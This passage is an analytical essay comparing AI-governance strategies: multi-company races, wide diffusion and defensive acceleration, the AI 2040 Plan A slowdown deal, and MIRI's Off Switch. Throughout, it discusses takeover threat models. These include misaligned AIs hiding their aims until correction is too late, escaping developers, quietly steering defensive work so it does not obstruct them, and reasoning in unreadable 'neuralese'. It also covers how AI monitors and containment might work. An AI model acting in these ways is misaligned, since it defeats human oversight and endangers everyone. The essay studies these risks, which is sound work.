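Veld also leaves out much of the usual case against competition. He gives little weight to racing because OpenBrain devotes only 3 percent of its computing power to alignment even in the original, where its American rivals are further behind, so pressure couldn't make it much more careless. This reasoning holds for OpenBrain, but a leader that would devote 30 percent to alignment if it had time would have much more to cut.

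A cleaner test would be to move the American rivals closer to OpenBrain and change nothing else. Elaris would then face the same alignment problem as OpenBrain, with less time to solve it, and Elara-3 might well be misaligned too.

Even the difference in polarity is temporary, because by November 2027 the president has merged the leading American projects in both Veld's story and AI 2027's original slowdown ending. Competition helps in Veld's version because one of the companies has tried a safer approach by the time of the merger, and the government can adopt it. This supports having several independent attempts early on and is compatible with a single project later.

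### What a close race changes

Veld expects a close race among several companies to have three main effects. The first is that companies race harder and spend less of their computing power on safety, which raises the risk of catastrophe.

The second is that companies release powerful models earlier, because they need customers and investors to pay for the next round of data centres. Veld thinks this probably reduces the danger from both misaligned AI and concentrated power. In *AI 2027*, the public sees what OpenBrain's models can do months late and has little say in what the company does. In Veld's version, people have already lost jobs and four have died by the time the memo leaks, so the public demands action and gets it.

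One reader of Veld's scenario objected that people would soon forget four deaths in a hospital, and guessed that it would take about 10,000 deaths to change politics. Events in 2026 give this objection some support. When Kokotajlo and his colleagues checked their forecasts in August, their largest error was on public concern about AI, which had not increased in the poll they had chosen, though they suspect the poll was a poor measure. Competition has not made companies reveal everything either, since Anthropic and OpenAI are close rivals and both reportedly hold much stronger models than they have released.

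The third effect is that AI systems vary more, which makes it more likely that somebody builds an aligned one and also that somebody builds a misaligned one. Veld doesn't know whether this is good or bad overall, because that depends on which kind would win.

Lifland expects many of the same effects, and adds that having several competing companies would make it harder for a small group to seize power. But he warns that the balance might not last. If the government favours one company and relies on its AI, that company could probably crush the others. In a fast takeoff, a company only two months ahead might also be able to buy its rivals' chips, because it could do far more with them.

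### Would the aligned AI win?

Veld lists two advantages for each side. An aligned AI can tell the truth about itself, which is easier to sustain than a lie, and people who recognise that it is aligned will support it. A misaligned AI can exploit any field where attack is easier than defence, such as biological weapons or hacking, and doesn't have to obey laws or wait for permission.

In the story, the government has the two leading American models test each other, but honesty helps less than one might hope, because Agent-4 is the more capable of the two and human experts find the results ambiguous. Officials shut Agent-4 down based on a judgement of probability.

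Human support matters far more, because it gives Elara-3 most of the country's AI computing power, which lets it overtake the misaligned systems within weeks. Lifland similarly argues that any AI that escaped from its developer would fall behind the systems inside the leading companies, because those companies own most of the world's AI chips and the escaped AI would have little to run on.

A fast takeoff helps whichever side has more chips, which in this story is the aligned side. Veld thinks that if Elara-3 had needed longer to pull ahead, its opponents would have kept exploiting the fields that favour attackers and eventually taken over. If the government had backed Agent-4 by mistake, the same speed would have helped Agent-4.

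### Criticism, revisions and the record so far

Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objected that *AI 2027* has the leading AI's capabilities grow rapidly while everyone else's defences barely improve. The most damaging criticism on polarity comes from Lifland himself, who now thinks a close race is more likely than one company staying ahead. When he and Kokotajlo began drafting in early 2024, OpenAI seemed to be ahead, and they assumed that one company would keep its lead. The gap was narrowing by the time of publication, but changing that assumption would have meant rewriting the whole scenario. Lifland says the team could have foreseen a close race because no single company was going to have most of the computing power.

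Many readers took the title as a firm prediction. The authors had considered 2027 the most likely single year for superhuman AI, but their median estimates, the dates they thought as likely to be too early as too late, were later. Lifland's median for AI that could replace the best programmers was 2030. Their estimates have since moved in both directions:

- In July 2025 they revised their model, which pushed its median date for such programmers back by a year and a half.
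- In February 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65 percent of the predicted pace.
- In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the full automation of coding forward from late 2029 to mid-2028.
- In August, the AI Futures Project put the pace at 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's. At 75 percent, AI would fully automate coding in mid-2027.

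The August update also used a simpler method, based on how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo estimated that AI made them twice as fast, that the gain above normal speed was doubling every five months, and that full automation would correspond to 20 times normal speed. The gain then has to grow from one to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months. That points to full automation in spring 2028. Two other methods gave similar dates, which the authors found encouraging, but all three methods rest partly on guesses about what full automation would look like.

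The revised takeoff model also accounts for the time it takes to train a new AI after somebody discovers a better method, which makes the fastest takeoffs less likely. The August forecasts assume that AI development goes as fast as technically feasible, with no government intervention to slow it.

The detailed predictions in AI 2027 have a mixed record. An outside review in April, *ai 2027 tracker one year of predictions vs reality*, judged 27 of 53 to be confirmed, ahead of schedule or on track, and only four to be behind. It classed 13 as emerging and nine as not yet testable. The AI 2027 team considers its account of early 2026, when AI takes over much of the coding, very accurate. The prediction of a six-month gap between the best American and Chinese models was also nearly right, as the measured gap was about seven months.

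AI 2027 was wrong about Chinese policy. In the scenario, Beijing begins merging its AI companies into one national effort in mid-2026, but by August there was no sign of this. The AI 2027 team doubts that real companies have reached the level of security the scenario gives OpenBrain by then, partly because Anthropic and OpenAI can't yet secure themselves against their own AI agents.

The speed of research looks close to the forecast. In the scenario, OpenBrain's AI makes algorithms improve twice as fast by the end of 2026. Better algorithms account for about half of all AI progress, so overall progress would be about one and a half times as fast as without AI. METR's estimate for Anthropic in October was about twice the historical rate, with AI responsible for most of the increase. The estimate is very uncertain, but Anthropic may have been slightly ahead of the fictional company.

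An error of a year or two in the dates would matter little to the dispute over whether one company or several will lead. Veld expects much the same events if superhuman AI arrives in 2030 or 2035, as long as takeoff is fast. The mistake of assuming a single leading company matters more, because it changes who is in a position to stop.

### Time to stop, and one success

The outcome of *AI 2027* depends on whether the leader has enough time to stop. The committee's main reason for continuing is that DeepCent is only two months behind. With a nine-month lead, OpenBrain could spend three months on a safer model and still be six months ahead, so the argument for continuing would be much weaker. Because it shortens the lead, China's theft of the model does as much damage as any technical failure. American rivals one month behind would leave OpenBrain even less time, unless the government made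 all the companies slow down together.

A leader can gain time through a longer lead or a verified slowdown agreed with China. *AI 2040: Plan A* recommends the slowdown, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported. But time helps only if the leader is willing to use it. In the first ending, the president turns down a pause when the American lead is growing and China is asking for one.

Veld's version depends on at least one company's AI being aligned. If Elara-3 were misaligned too, the three systems would divide the universe among themselves, and people would keep only what the systems chose to leave them.

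Having several companies raises the chance that at least one aligns its AI only if racing doesn't lower each company's chance too much. Suppose that a single company with plenty of time has a 30 percent chance of aligning its AI. Three hurried companies with independent chances would be more likely to produce at least one success if each had a chance above about 11 percent. But if all three use the same methods and succeed or fail together, any loss of care makes success less likely than with the single company. Lifland told AXRP that he is very unsure how closely the companies' results would be linked.

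## The case for spreading AI widely: AI as Normal Technology and defensive acceleration

In the *AI 2027* scenarios, people keep control only if at least one leading AI is aligned. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, would rather make society able to withstand misaligned or misused AI. Vitalik Buterin, the Ethereum founder who criticised the original scenario, wants the same. All three want capable AI to be widely available, partly so that defenders have it too.

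### Slow adoption and ordinary control

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which took decades to change how people lived and worked. Factory owners gained little from electricity until they had redesigned their factories around production lines. Electric power barely affected productivity figures for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station.

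Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread gradually, because people have to change their habits and workplaces before a new product is much use to them. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5 percent of working hours. They call this spread "diffusion", by which they mean the public's use of AI, not the number of developers at the frontier. They think AI's benefits and dangers come mainly from its use, so even very fast progress in the laboratory would leave society time to adjust.

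*AI as Normal Technology* also predicts that people will stay in charge by ordinary means, because a business gains little from AI it can't rely on. A hospital could audit a system before buying it, give it access only to the records it needs, and install a mechanism that stops it when something looks wrong. An AI would have to do well at minor tasks before anyone trusted it with major ones. If a robot stole paperclips because its owner had asked for them quickly, the owner would be unlikely to put it in charge of a factory.

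An AI that concealed its aims could pass those early tests. Narayanan and Kapoor treat deception as an engineering problem and say developers can tackle it by examining a model's internal workings and using other AI to detect it. They call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning further research might show the true risk to be zero. They also doubt that any AI will be meaningfully more capable than people using AI.

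### Why they prefer resilience to nonproliferation

Nonproliferation means limiting how many actors can obtain powerful AI, for example through licences, chip export controls or a ban on open models, which anyone can download and run. Narayanan and Kapoor think it would be very hard to enforce because many organisations already know how to build capable models, and falling costs let more of them do so each year. They think governments would need increasingly intrusive surveillance to keep up.

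"AI as Normal Technology" also argues that restricting advanced AI to a few developers would make society more fragile. If thousands of products rely on the same few models, a flaw in one model exposes every product built on it, much as worms in the 2000s spread through computers that all ran Microsoft Windows. And if someone steals a restricted model, or its alignment fails, a society that relied on the restriction has few other defenses.

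Resilience means preparing to limit the damage wherever an attack comes from. An email filter can block a fraudulent message whether a person or an AI wrote it. Companies that make synthetic DNA can screen orders for dangerous sequences. Narayanan and Kapoor expect such defences to work against misaligned AI as well as criminals, and they want defenders to have powerful AI so they can find weaknesses before attackers do.

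"AI as Normal Technology" admits that some of its advice could backfire. Early-warning systems and whistleblower protections should help whatever AI turns out to be like, but open models and more competition between developers could make a superintelligence harder to control. The paper recommends promoting open models and competition cautiously and being ready to change course.

### Buterin's response to AI 2027

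Buterin proposed defensive acceleration (d/acc) in a November 2023 essay. According to Fortune (2023), he was responding to a manifesto by the investor Marc Andreessen. The idea is to speed up technologies that protect people, rather than technology in general. Wiblin and Harris (2024), in *Vitalik Buterin on defensive acceleration and how to regulate AI*, divide these technologies into defenses against large physical threats, disease, cyberattack and manipulation.

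Buterin's *My response to AI 2027* (July 2025) applies the idea to the AI 2027 scenario. He accepts for the sake of argument that superhuman AI arrives as quickly as the scenario describes, but finds it inconsistent that cancer and ageing are cured by 2029 while everyone else's defences barely improve. If technology advances that fast, he argues, defenders should have some of it too.

In the scenario, the AI kills most people with engineered diseases. Buterin estimates that cleaner indoor air could cut the transmission of airborne disease by a factor of 4, instant tests that prompt people to isolate by a factor of 3, and a simple boost to the immune system by a factor of 1.5, for a combined factor of 18. A person with measles infects about 15 others where nobody is immune, so all three measures together would bring the average below one and an outbreak would die out.

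He is similarly hopeful about hacking. An AI that only attackers had would find many flaws in existing software, but if everyone had it, developers could find those flaws before releasing their code. To counter manipulation, he wants people to have AI that runs on their own devices and is loyal to them. A voter or an official facing a superhuman persuader would then have an adviser almost as capable.

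These defences could deter an attack without guaranteeing victory, because an AI that already held a powerful position might not risk an attack that would probably fail at least in part. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Buterin said a leader would be hardest to stop if a single breakthrough let it find all the others first.

Buterin therefore thinks it is dangerous to build one dominant AI and hope that it is aligned, because nobody would have countermeasures if it weren't. He also warns against racing China and against treating open models as simply bad. But he doesn't want faster progress at the frontier, open or otherwise. He would prefer superintelligence to come in ten years rather than three, and suggests a treaty on the most advanced hardware as the least intrusive way to delay it.

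### Similar advice from different premises

Narayanan and Kapoor favour resilience because they expect AI's effects to be gradual and human misuse to be the main danger. Buterin favours it because he thinks a superintelligence might attack. Both arguments support better disease surveillance and safer software. This is a good reason to invest in them, since they would be useful whichever premise is right.

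Buterin agrees less with Narayanan and Kapoor about who should have the most capable models. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that their case for open models would be much weaker if superintelligence arrived soon. Buterin's case would still hold, but only if defenders could use their models quickly enough to make a difference.

### Who would build the defences?

Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, reposted Buterin's essay with comments. He agreed that a real conflict would probably be messier than the one in the scenario, and that defenders could block any particular attack if a rival company had an aligned superintelligence. But he expected power to be too concentrated by then, because the leading companies would have merged with their competitors or driven them out of business. He also expected these companies' misaligned AI to be developing the technology meant to protect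 people.

Tom Davidson suggested that the company's staff could check the AI by asking it for the 50 most promising defensive projects, asking human experts for their own list, and looking for good ideas the AI had left out. Kokotajlo doubted this would settle anything. The AI could fund many impressive projects and neglect only those that would obstruct it, and the staff would struggle to agree on whether the omissions were sinister or just a difference of opinion.

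They also disagreed about how much a six-month lag would matter. Kokotajlo thought that aligned systems six months behind the leader would lose. Davidson replied that a takeover could depend on building physical infrastructure over several years, in which case six months would matter little. He took Buterin's argument as a further reason not to merge all development into one project. Kokotajlo said he would be more hopeful if several American companies were within three months of the frontier, but he expected that making a system aligned would set its developer back by more than that.

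Kokotajlo does share Buterin's worry about hostility to open models, and he agrees that a single dominant AI isn't the only way forward. He also prefers defences that protect potential victims to ones that hunt down attackers, but he doesn't think protective defences are always possible. For example, societies deal with murder by catching murderers because they can't put everyone in body armour.

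The AI Futures Project answered Narayanan and Kapoor in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025). It argued that the boldest users, rather than the most cautious, set the pace of adoption. Hospitals may take years to approve a diagnostic tool, but 76 percent of doctors in one study were already using ChatGPT for clinical decisions. AI companies face even fewer obstacles to using their own models for research, which is where an intelligence explosion would begin. The AI Futures Project also argued that ordinary security works because most attackers have limited resources. Against an intelligence service or a superintelligence, it matters much more whether one's own agents are secretly working for the enemy.

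### Misuse and incomplete defences

Open models give new abilities to attackers as well as defenders. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reports in his newsletter on an experiment in which novices with access to language models were 4.16 times as accurate on biosecurity-related problems as those who had only the internet. In another issue, he describes a prototype computer virus that runs open models on the machines it infects and uses them to work out how to infect more. The researchers who built it didn't need any AI company's permission, and a company couldn't have stopped it by closing an account.

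Restricting access doesn't prevent misuse either. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that criminals and state-backed groups had used its models to help design bombs and deadly pathogens (Barrett, 2026, *Making Sense of AI Dread?*). Anthropic doesn't release those models for others to run, so it could at least monitor how people used them. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that this is an advantage of closed models.

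*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) replies that someone who knows how to make a biological weapon still has to obtain materials, use specialised equipment and have practical skill, and that governments can intervene at each of these stages. The experiment with novices tested their answers to problems, so it doesn't show that they could have made a weapon. But a cyberattack has fewer physical steps at which anyone could intervene.

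A defence also has to be in place wherever an attack might come, because an attacker needs only one opening. Buterin's 18-fold reduction in transmission assumes nearly everyone has the protection. If only half of transmission takes place in buildings with clean air, the fourfold reduction from air treatment becomes 1.6-fold, and the whole set of measures reduces transmission about sevenfold. Someone with measles would then infect about two others, and the outbreak would grow.

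Slow adoption makes it harder to defend against attacks that use AI, though Narayanan and Kapoor find it reassuring about jobs. They acknowledge that attackers can skip the long process organisations go through to adopt new technology, and that schools, hospitals and power grids are at real risk. They put open models only months behind the best closed ones. If open models are six months behind and a hospital needs 18 months to secure its systems, the hospital is exposed for a year.

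Advocates of spreading AI widely cite software security as a precedent. Automated tools for finding software flaws have outperformed people for years, and anyone can download them, yet they became a core part of defence. Defenders know their own systems better than attackers do and can test them first. The transition was painful, and for a time 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. A society can learn from attacks like those, but it might not recover from an engineered pandemic.

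Eliezer Yudkowsky, commenting on Kokotajlo's post, doubted that people would build the defences in time even where they could. He asked why nobody had built an AI to talk people out of delusions before chatbots began encouraging them. Kapoor and Narayanan share some of this pessimism. Resilience needs legislation, funding and cooperation between many agencies, and they say the US government is bad at all three. They still prefer to improve ordinary policymaking, because restrictions would gain only a few months and might fail after a single breakthrough that made training cheaper.

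Some kinds of attack may remain easier than defence however much anyone spends on defence. Buterin's calculation doesn't cover mosquito-sized drones or mirror life, organisms built from mirror-image molecules that immune systems might fail to recognise. He argues that neither could give an AI the sudden, clean victory in the scenario, and that it is easier to see how to defend against them. This argument is much less specific than the one he makes about airborne disease.

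### What has changed since 2025

In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* in *Asterisk*, a joint statement with three of the *AI 2027* team. Both sides agreed that alignment was unsolved, that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned, and that wider use of AI in the economy was generally good and could help defenders. They also agreed that AI would be a normal technology until "strong AGI", meaning systems that match the best humans at virtually everything, and would not be normal if strong AGI arrived within a decade. Narayanan and Kapoor didn't expect it that soon, because they thought such systems would need long experience in the real world.

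According to the statement, AI before strong AGI would mostly be a tool, unable to work alone for long periods. That prediction now looks wrong, given the growth in METR's time horizons. Kapoor and Narayanan, writing with several colleagues in their newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*, accepted in May 2026 that there was "mounting evidence" of agents working for very long periods on certain tasks with little or no help. OpenAI was still testing the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July, so a system can behave dangerously in the outside world before anyone has decided to adopt it.

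The forecast of slow economic change has done better. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) examined whether AI is a normal technology. According to Kapoor and Narayanan, he found average economic growth, American unemployment below 5 percent, and rising employment and wages even in jobs that had seemed vulnerable. Thompson accepted their view of the labour market but not of the risks, because AI can develop dangerous abilities that its makers don't foresee. Labour market data are also weak evidence about an intelligence explosion, which could begin inside a few companies while most workplaces changed slowly.

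Narayanan and Kapoor have since qualified their position. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) says the framework is right "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as AI that improves itself, and that people should take this possibility seriously. In November, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a research organisation to study such questions. They call advanced AI transformative but still expect human institutions to limit how fast it changes society. They describe resilience as the most neglected defence.

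### Defence in every catastrophic domain

The case for spreading AI widely depends on whether defence can keep pace with attack in every domain where failure would be catastrophic. If it can, a leader with better AI has no decisive strategic advantage, and one misaligned system isn't enough to cause disaster. Wide access then helps because it gives more people the means to defend themselves.

Failure to defend against just one kind of threat could reverse the advice to spread AI widely. Suppose defence has an independent 90 percent chance of keeping up in each of Buterin's four categories. The chance that it keeps up in all four is only 66 percent. If it failed against engineered disease, for example, excellent computer security would help little, and every additional holder of a capable model could cause a catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves oppose restricting AI's cybersecurity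 abilities only as long as the balance continues to favour defenders.

Governments might still be able to deal with the exception without restricting AI in general, for instance by controlling laboratory materials. Where no such physical bottleneck exists, they would have to limit who holds the most capable models or delay those models until the defences were ready. If restrictions gain only a few months, as Kapoor and Narayanan estimate, limiting who holds the models looks weak unless the main AI powers enforce the limits together. Buterin's hardware treaty would also need their cooperation.

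## Agreements to slow or halt: AI 2040: Plan A and MIRI's Off Switch

*AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, describes how the main AI powers could enforce limits together. In its scenario, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence, which would otherwise arrive in 2030, until 2040. Its six authors include Kokotajlo, Lifland and Dean, who also worked on *AI 2027*. Unlike that scenario, *Plan A* recommends the policies it depicts. Scott Alexander explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* that American leaders choose wisely because the authors wrote them that way, while other governments cheat whenever they would benefit.

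### The deal and its four principles

*What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) summarises the main events. In 2029 the American president proposes a joint slowdown. China accepts, partly because it fears what the United States might do if it reached superintelligence first. Owners of large data centres and chip factories declare what they have bought and sold, and each country sends inspectors to the other. By the end of the year, each is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1 percent of AI computing power. All new training stops in the meantime, though companies can still run existing models for customers.

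Research restarts in 2030 under a cap on AI capabilities. The two countries raise the cap together until 2035, when AI matches the best human experts in every field, then hold it there. In 2040 regulators allow a careful move towards superintelligence.

Kokotajlo set out the deal's four principles in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. The first is to buy time. He expects that developers will have to stop several times on the way to superintelligence, and sometimes restart training with a different design. They also can't rely on trial and error, because a misaligned system that understands its situation may hide its aims until it is too late to correct them.

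Kokotajlo doubts that human researchers alone could solve alignment even in a decade. Under the plan, developers would build AI researchers about as good as the best human ones, keep them in data centres they couldn't escape from, and have AI systems from other companies watch them. Perhaps a billion of these AI researchers would then work on alignment. If they hadn't solved it by 2040, the pause would continue.

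The second principle is total research transparency. Companies would publish almost everything about how they train models, including live logs of what their research computers are doing. Customers' conversations and the models' weights would stay private. Kokotajlo prefers this to monthly visits by government auditors, because a company could misbehave between visits or fool a few officials, whereas rival companies and foreign governments would study the logs constantly.

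Transparency would also make inventing better algorithms less profitable, since competitors could copy them at once. In comments on the announcement, the AI Futures Project calls this an advantage, because it wants progress to come mainly from adding chips. One commenter objected that being first would still be profitable. Another reported that Dean had since accepted that most of the slowdown in algorithmic progress would have to come from regulation.

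The third principle is to let many companies and countries reach the frontier, and the fourth is to keep progress reversible. Governments can switch off or destroy a data centre, but they can't recall an algorithm once it has spread. New chips would stop working unless they kept receiving coded messages from the rival country. Each country would also build its new data centres within easy reach of the other's forces, with American ones in a place such as Mongolia and Chinese ones in a place such as Canada.

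If the deal collapsed, each country could destroy the other's new computing power without bombing its territory. Plan A calls this mutually assured compute destruction. It resembles the threat in MAIM, but the two sides agree in advance on what each may destroy and make it easy to destroy.

### Why people who fear misalignment favour diffusion here

*AI 2040: Plan A* mostly expects misalignment if companies keep racing, which is usually a reason to want few developers. In *AI 2027*, for example, the main argument for continuing to use a model suspected of being misaligned was that a rival was two months behind.

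A verified ceiling removes that argument. If every rival has to stop at the same ceiling, and everyone can see that it has, a company with no lead can still take six months to fix a dangerous flaw, because its competitors can catch up but can't overtake it.

Kokotajlo therefore expects AI capabilities to spread without a separate policy. Dozens of companies would eventually have similar systems, making it harder for one company or president to dominate and providing independently trained AIs that could monitor one another.

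Diffusion is therefore attractive under Plan A's assumptions only while the limit holds. Without the limit, diffusion would put dozens of developers into a race, and the misalignment risk that Plan A assumes would be a strong reason to want fewer. Anthropic's plan instead gives a leader time to be careful by keeping its main rival behind.

### Can governments verify the limit?

The size of frontier data centres offers the best chance of verification. Kokotajlo estimates that about 99 percent of the computing power useful for AI progress is in large facilities that companies could declare. Checking them would add perhaps 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of a new data centre. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) independently concludes that countries could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. This is a judgement about what engineers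 could build, since countries would still have to install special-purpose hardware and build a data centre that both sides trust.

A government could still hide some chips. In one branch of the scenario, China runs a secret project with computing power equal to 500,000 Nvidia H100 chips. The world has the equivalent of about 200 million H100s at the start of 2029, half of them used for AI research, so the secret project has about 0.5 percent as much computing power as legitimate researchers. Astral Codex Ten reports that the team calculated it would take more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage with roughly this many hidden chips.

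To people who think a small secret project would be much faster than he expects, Kokotajlo replies that if 100,000 hidden chips could produce superintelligence in two years, the leading companies could do it in a few months, and the present race would be even more dangerous than he believes. This is a good reply to people who would rather race than risk being cheated, but it doesn't show that the deal would hold if someone found an algorithm that efficient.

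*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan explains in detail how governments would see and destroy computing power but barely covers how they would decide what to allow. One commenter on the announcement raised a similar concern with a hypothetical case. An Indian company publishes a vague paper about a new training dataset, with approval from a lenient regulator, and companies elsewhere copy the technique before American officials have finished asking about it. A month later, tests suggest that the technique may make models more deceptive, and the president has to decide whether to threaten other countries over an ambiguous score.

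That commenter doubted that such a system could slow algorithmic progress by more than half. Live logs might show what the company's paper left out, but governments would still have to agree whether the technique was dangerous enough to ban.

### The authors' odds

The authors give the plan or something like it a 5 to 20 percent chance, while Hamamoto reports a range of 3 to 15 percent from one of the scenario's supplements. Five authors who gave estimates in that supplement thought a near-maximum-speed race was more likely, at 25 to 50 percent. Even if governments adopted Plan A, Kokotajlo sees about a 15 percent chance of total catastrophe, which he compares to making everyone play Russian roulette.

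Lifland estimated the chance of avoiding a misaligned takeover if the United States attempted different strategies from early 2029. He gave 25 percent to racing, 40 percent to a leading company that spends some of its lead on safety, 50 percent to sabotaging China to gain time, and 72 percent to Plan A. His estimates are higher for strategies with longer takeoffs, which range from about one year under racing to about six under Plan A. He has little confidence in the exact numbers, which are personal judgements rather than model outputs. Greenblatt (2025), who later co-wrote AI 2040: Plan A, had put the risk of takeover at 7 percent with strong international cooperation and a ten-year takeoff, and at 75 percent with almost no safety effort.

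Kokotajlo has also changed his mind and now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first, then ask China to match it. One rule might require companies to use 80 percent of their computing power for customers and 20 percent for research and training, compared with roughly half for research now. He guesses that this would slow American progress by 25 to 50 percent, and that China would slow down too because it copies so much from American companies. According to Hamamoto, he suggested to a Senate subcommittee in September that the research share fall to around 10 percent.

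### Davidson's "dry tinder" objection

Tom Davidson argues in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* that the deal would make any breakdown of the deal more dangerous. He compares it to stopping a fire at the city gates and then filling the city with wooden structures for studying fire. The deal holds back software progress while the number of chips keeps growing, so if it breaks down, whoever starts an intelligence explosion will have far more computing power than anyone has in 2030.

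Davidson takes his figures from the plan. Computing power grows about fivefold a year from 2030 to the start of 2033, or roughly 100-fold in total. It grows at that rate for another year and then slows, increasing roughly another 100-fold by 2040. The plan estimates that every tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. A hundredfold increase is two tenfold steps, so it makes the explosion about 25 times faster (5 × 5). The four steps by 2040 make it about 625 times faster, which Davidson rounds to 600.

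One commenter on *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* objected that some steps, such as an experiment that needs a week to produce a result, take a fixed time however many chips a developer has. The last column below shows how much this could matter, assuming that more chips can't shorten a tenth of an intelligence explosion that would otherwise have taken a year.

| When the deal fails | Computing power compared with 2030 | Length of the explosion on Davidson's figures | Length if a tenth of it can't speed up |
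|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 1 times | 1 year | 1 year |
| 2033 | 100 times | 15 days | 50 days |
| 2040 | 10,000 times | 14 hours | 37 days |

The commenter's point greatly weakens the most alarming number, and 37 days might give other countries time to respond. But the explosion would still be about ten times faster than without the deal. Kokotajlo accepts the basic problem, and told 80,000 Hours that a country one year from superintelligence in 2029 might be only a month from it by 2033.

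Software adds to the danger. Companies would publish new algorithms and the countries in the deal would forbid the riskiest ones, so a country that broke the deal could start using all the forbidden ones at once. Diffusion makes the plan safer while it works, but if the plan fails, many more companies and countries would have the chips and knowledge to start an intelligence explosion. Each would have a reason to go first if it feared that another was about to.

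### Would a country destroy the data centres?

The plan's main protection against this is compute destruction, which Davidson doubts would work. Detection might take days when an intelligence explosion takes only weeks or hours. Before losing its data centres, the cheating country could copy its new models and algorithms elsewhere, or send troops to defend the sites. A third power would complicate matters further, because if only China could reach some of Europe's data centres, the United States would have to trust China to destroy them.

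His greatest doubt is whether a government would choose to carry out the threat. Fear of retaliation stops countries from attacking under nuclear deterrence, but it could also stop them from enforcing a deal that relies on compute destruction. Suppose the United States secretly starts an intelligence explosion. China could destroy the American data centres, but the United States would then destroy China's, and both economies would suffer terribly. China could keep its data centres by racing instead.

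Destroying the data centres would also leave China worse placed to win the race. In the scenario, the United States has 35 percent of the world's computing power in 2040 and China has 20 percent. Each also keeps some older chips in storage, beyond the other's reach. The United States has 80 percent of these stored chips and China has 8 percent. After the destruction, China would therefore have a tenth of America's computing power, down from more than half.

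The destruction would have to include robots and chip factories as well as data centres, because any that survived could quickly replace the data centres. By then, robots and chip factories would make up most of the physical economy. Davidson points out that Nvidia persuaded the American government to lift export controls on its chips, and he expects far stronger lobbying against a plan to destroy so much. He suggests that reliable AI systems might carry out the destruction automatically. That would make the threat more believable, but a false alarm could then wreck the world economy, and people would have to trust AI with the weapons.

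Kokotajlo's general defence is that destruction should be costly enough that governments use it only as a last resort, but not so violent that it starts a world war. He also expects cheating to show up in live logs about as soon as anyone could notice it. This helps with slow detection but not with Davidson's main doubt. Kokotajlo himself says that a country would have to assume its rival would retaliate. The threat is credible only if leaders believe that an uncontrolled intelligence explosion would probably be worse than losing most of their economy. Leaders who had come to think alignment was easy would have little reason to carry out the threat.

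Davidson also worries that China would be more likely to win if the race resumed after the slowdown. By then, its algorithms would be nearly as good as those of the United States, and it would have far more chips relative to the United States than it has today. He considers this less important than the fall in takeover risk, and he is sympathetic to the plan overall.

### Limiting hardware, or shutting down

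Davidson would start by limiting hardware instead. Countries would ban new chip factories and extra computing power, and let capabilities rise slowly through better software. If the agreement then broke down, an intelligence explosion would be no faster than one today.

This has a safety drawback. Developers with plenty of chips can use large models that reason in ordinary language, which people can read, but with few chips they would be more tempted to use "neuralese", in which a model reasons in strings of numbers that nobody can follow. Secret projects can also get hold of software more easily than data centres. Davidson isn't sure which approach is safer, but thinks it is easier to add chips later than to persuade countries to destroy trillions of dollars' worth of them. That makes limiting hardware the better way to begin while nobody knows whether destroying chips would work.

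The AI Futures Project defends its preference for chips over algorithms, but only for a deal that includes destroying compute. Davidson's impression is that the group is also unsure which approach is better. It came close to his position when it replied to a commenter who proposed destroying the chip factories and the machines that equip them, so that anyone who broke the deal would need 10 to 20 years to rebuild. The group said this might be as good as Plan A or better.

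AI 2040: Plan A counts MIRI's proposal as a version of Plan S, the scenario's shutdown variant, in which countries stop frontier training indefinitely but keep running existing models. It is sympathetic to Plan S but prefers Plan A, mainly because it expects a shutdown to collapse within a decade or so, after which the race would restart with less progress on alignment.

Secret projects also matter more in a shutdown. Under Plan A, 100,000 hidden chips would give a country little advantage because legitimate projects would be far ahead. If everyone else had stopped, the same chips might eventually produce the world's most capable AI. The commenter answered that chips wear out after about five years, that spies would probably discover the project, and that countries willing to blow up their own factories would bomb it.

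### MIRI's four trajectories

MIRI favours a halt because it thinks alignment is much harder than Plan A assumes. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, describe four directions the world could take and find only one acceptable. (This is Peter Barnett, not the Barnett who distinguished the meanings of "concentrated".)

An Off Switch is the technical, legal and institutional infrastructure that would let countries stop dangerous AI development whenever they decided to. A Halt is the decision to use it, which might stop that development for decades. Barnett and Scher want governments to build the Off Switch now, before they agree on whether to use it. They argue that even people who doubt the danger from misalignment should want one, since being able to monitor and restrict AI would also help against terrorism.

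| Trajectory | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting bad regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Off Switch and Halt** | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| **US National Project:** the government races for global control of AI | High | Low | High | High |
| **Light-Touch:** private companies compete under little regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| **Threat of Sabotage:** countries slow each other down, as in MAIM | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

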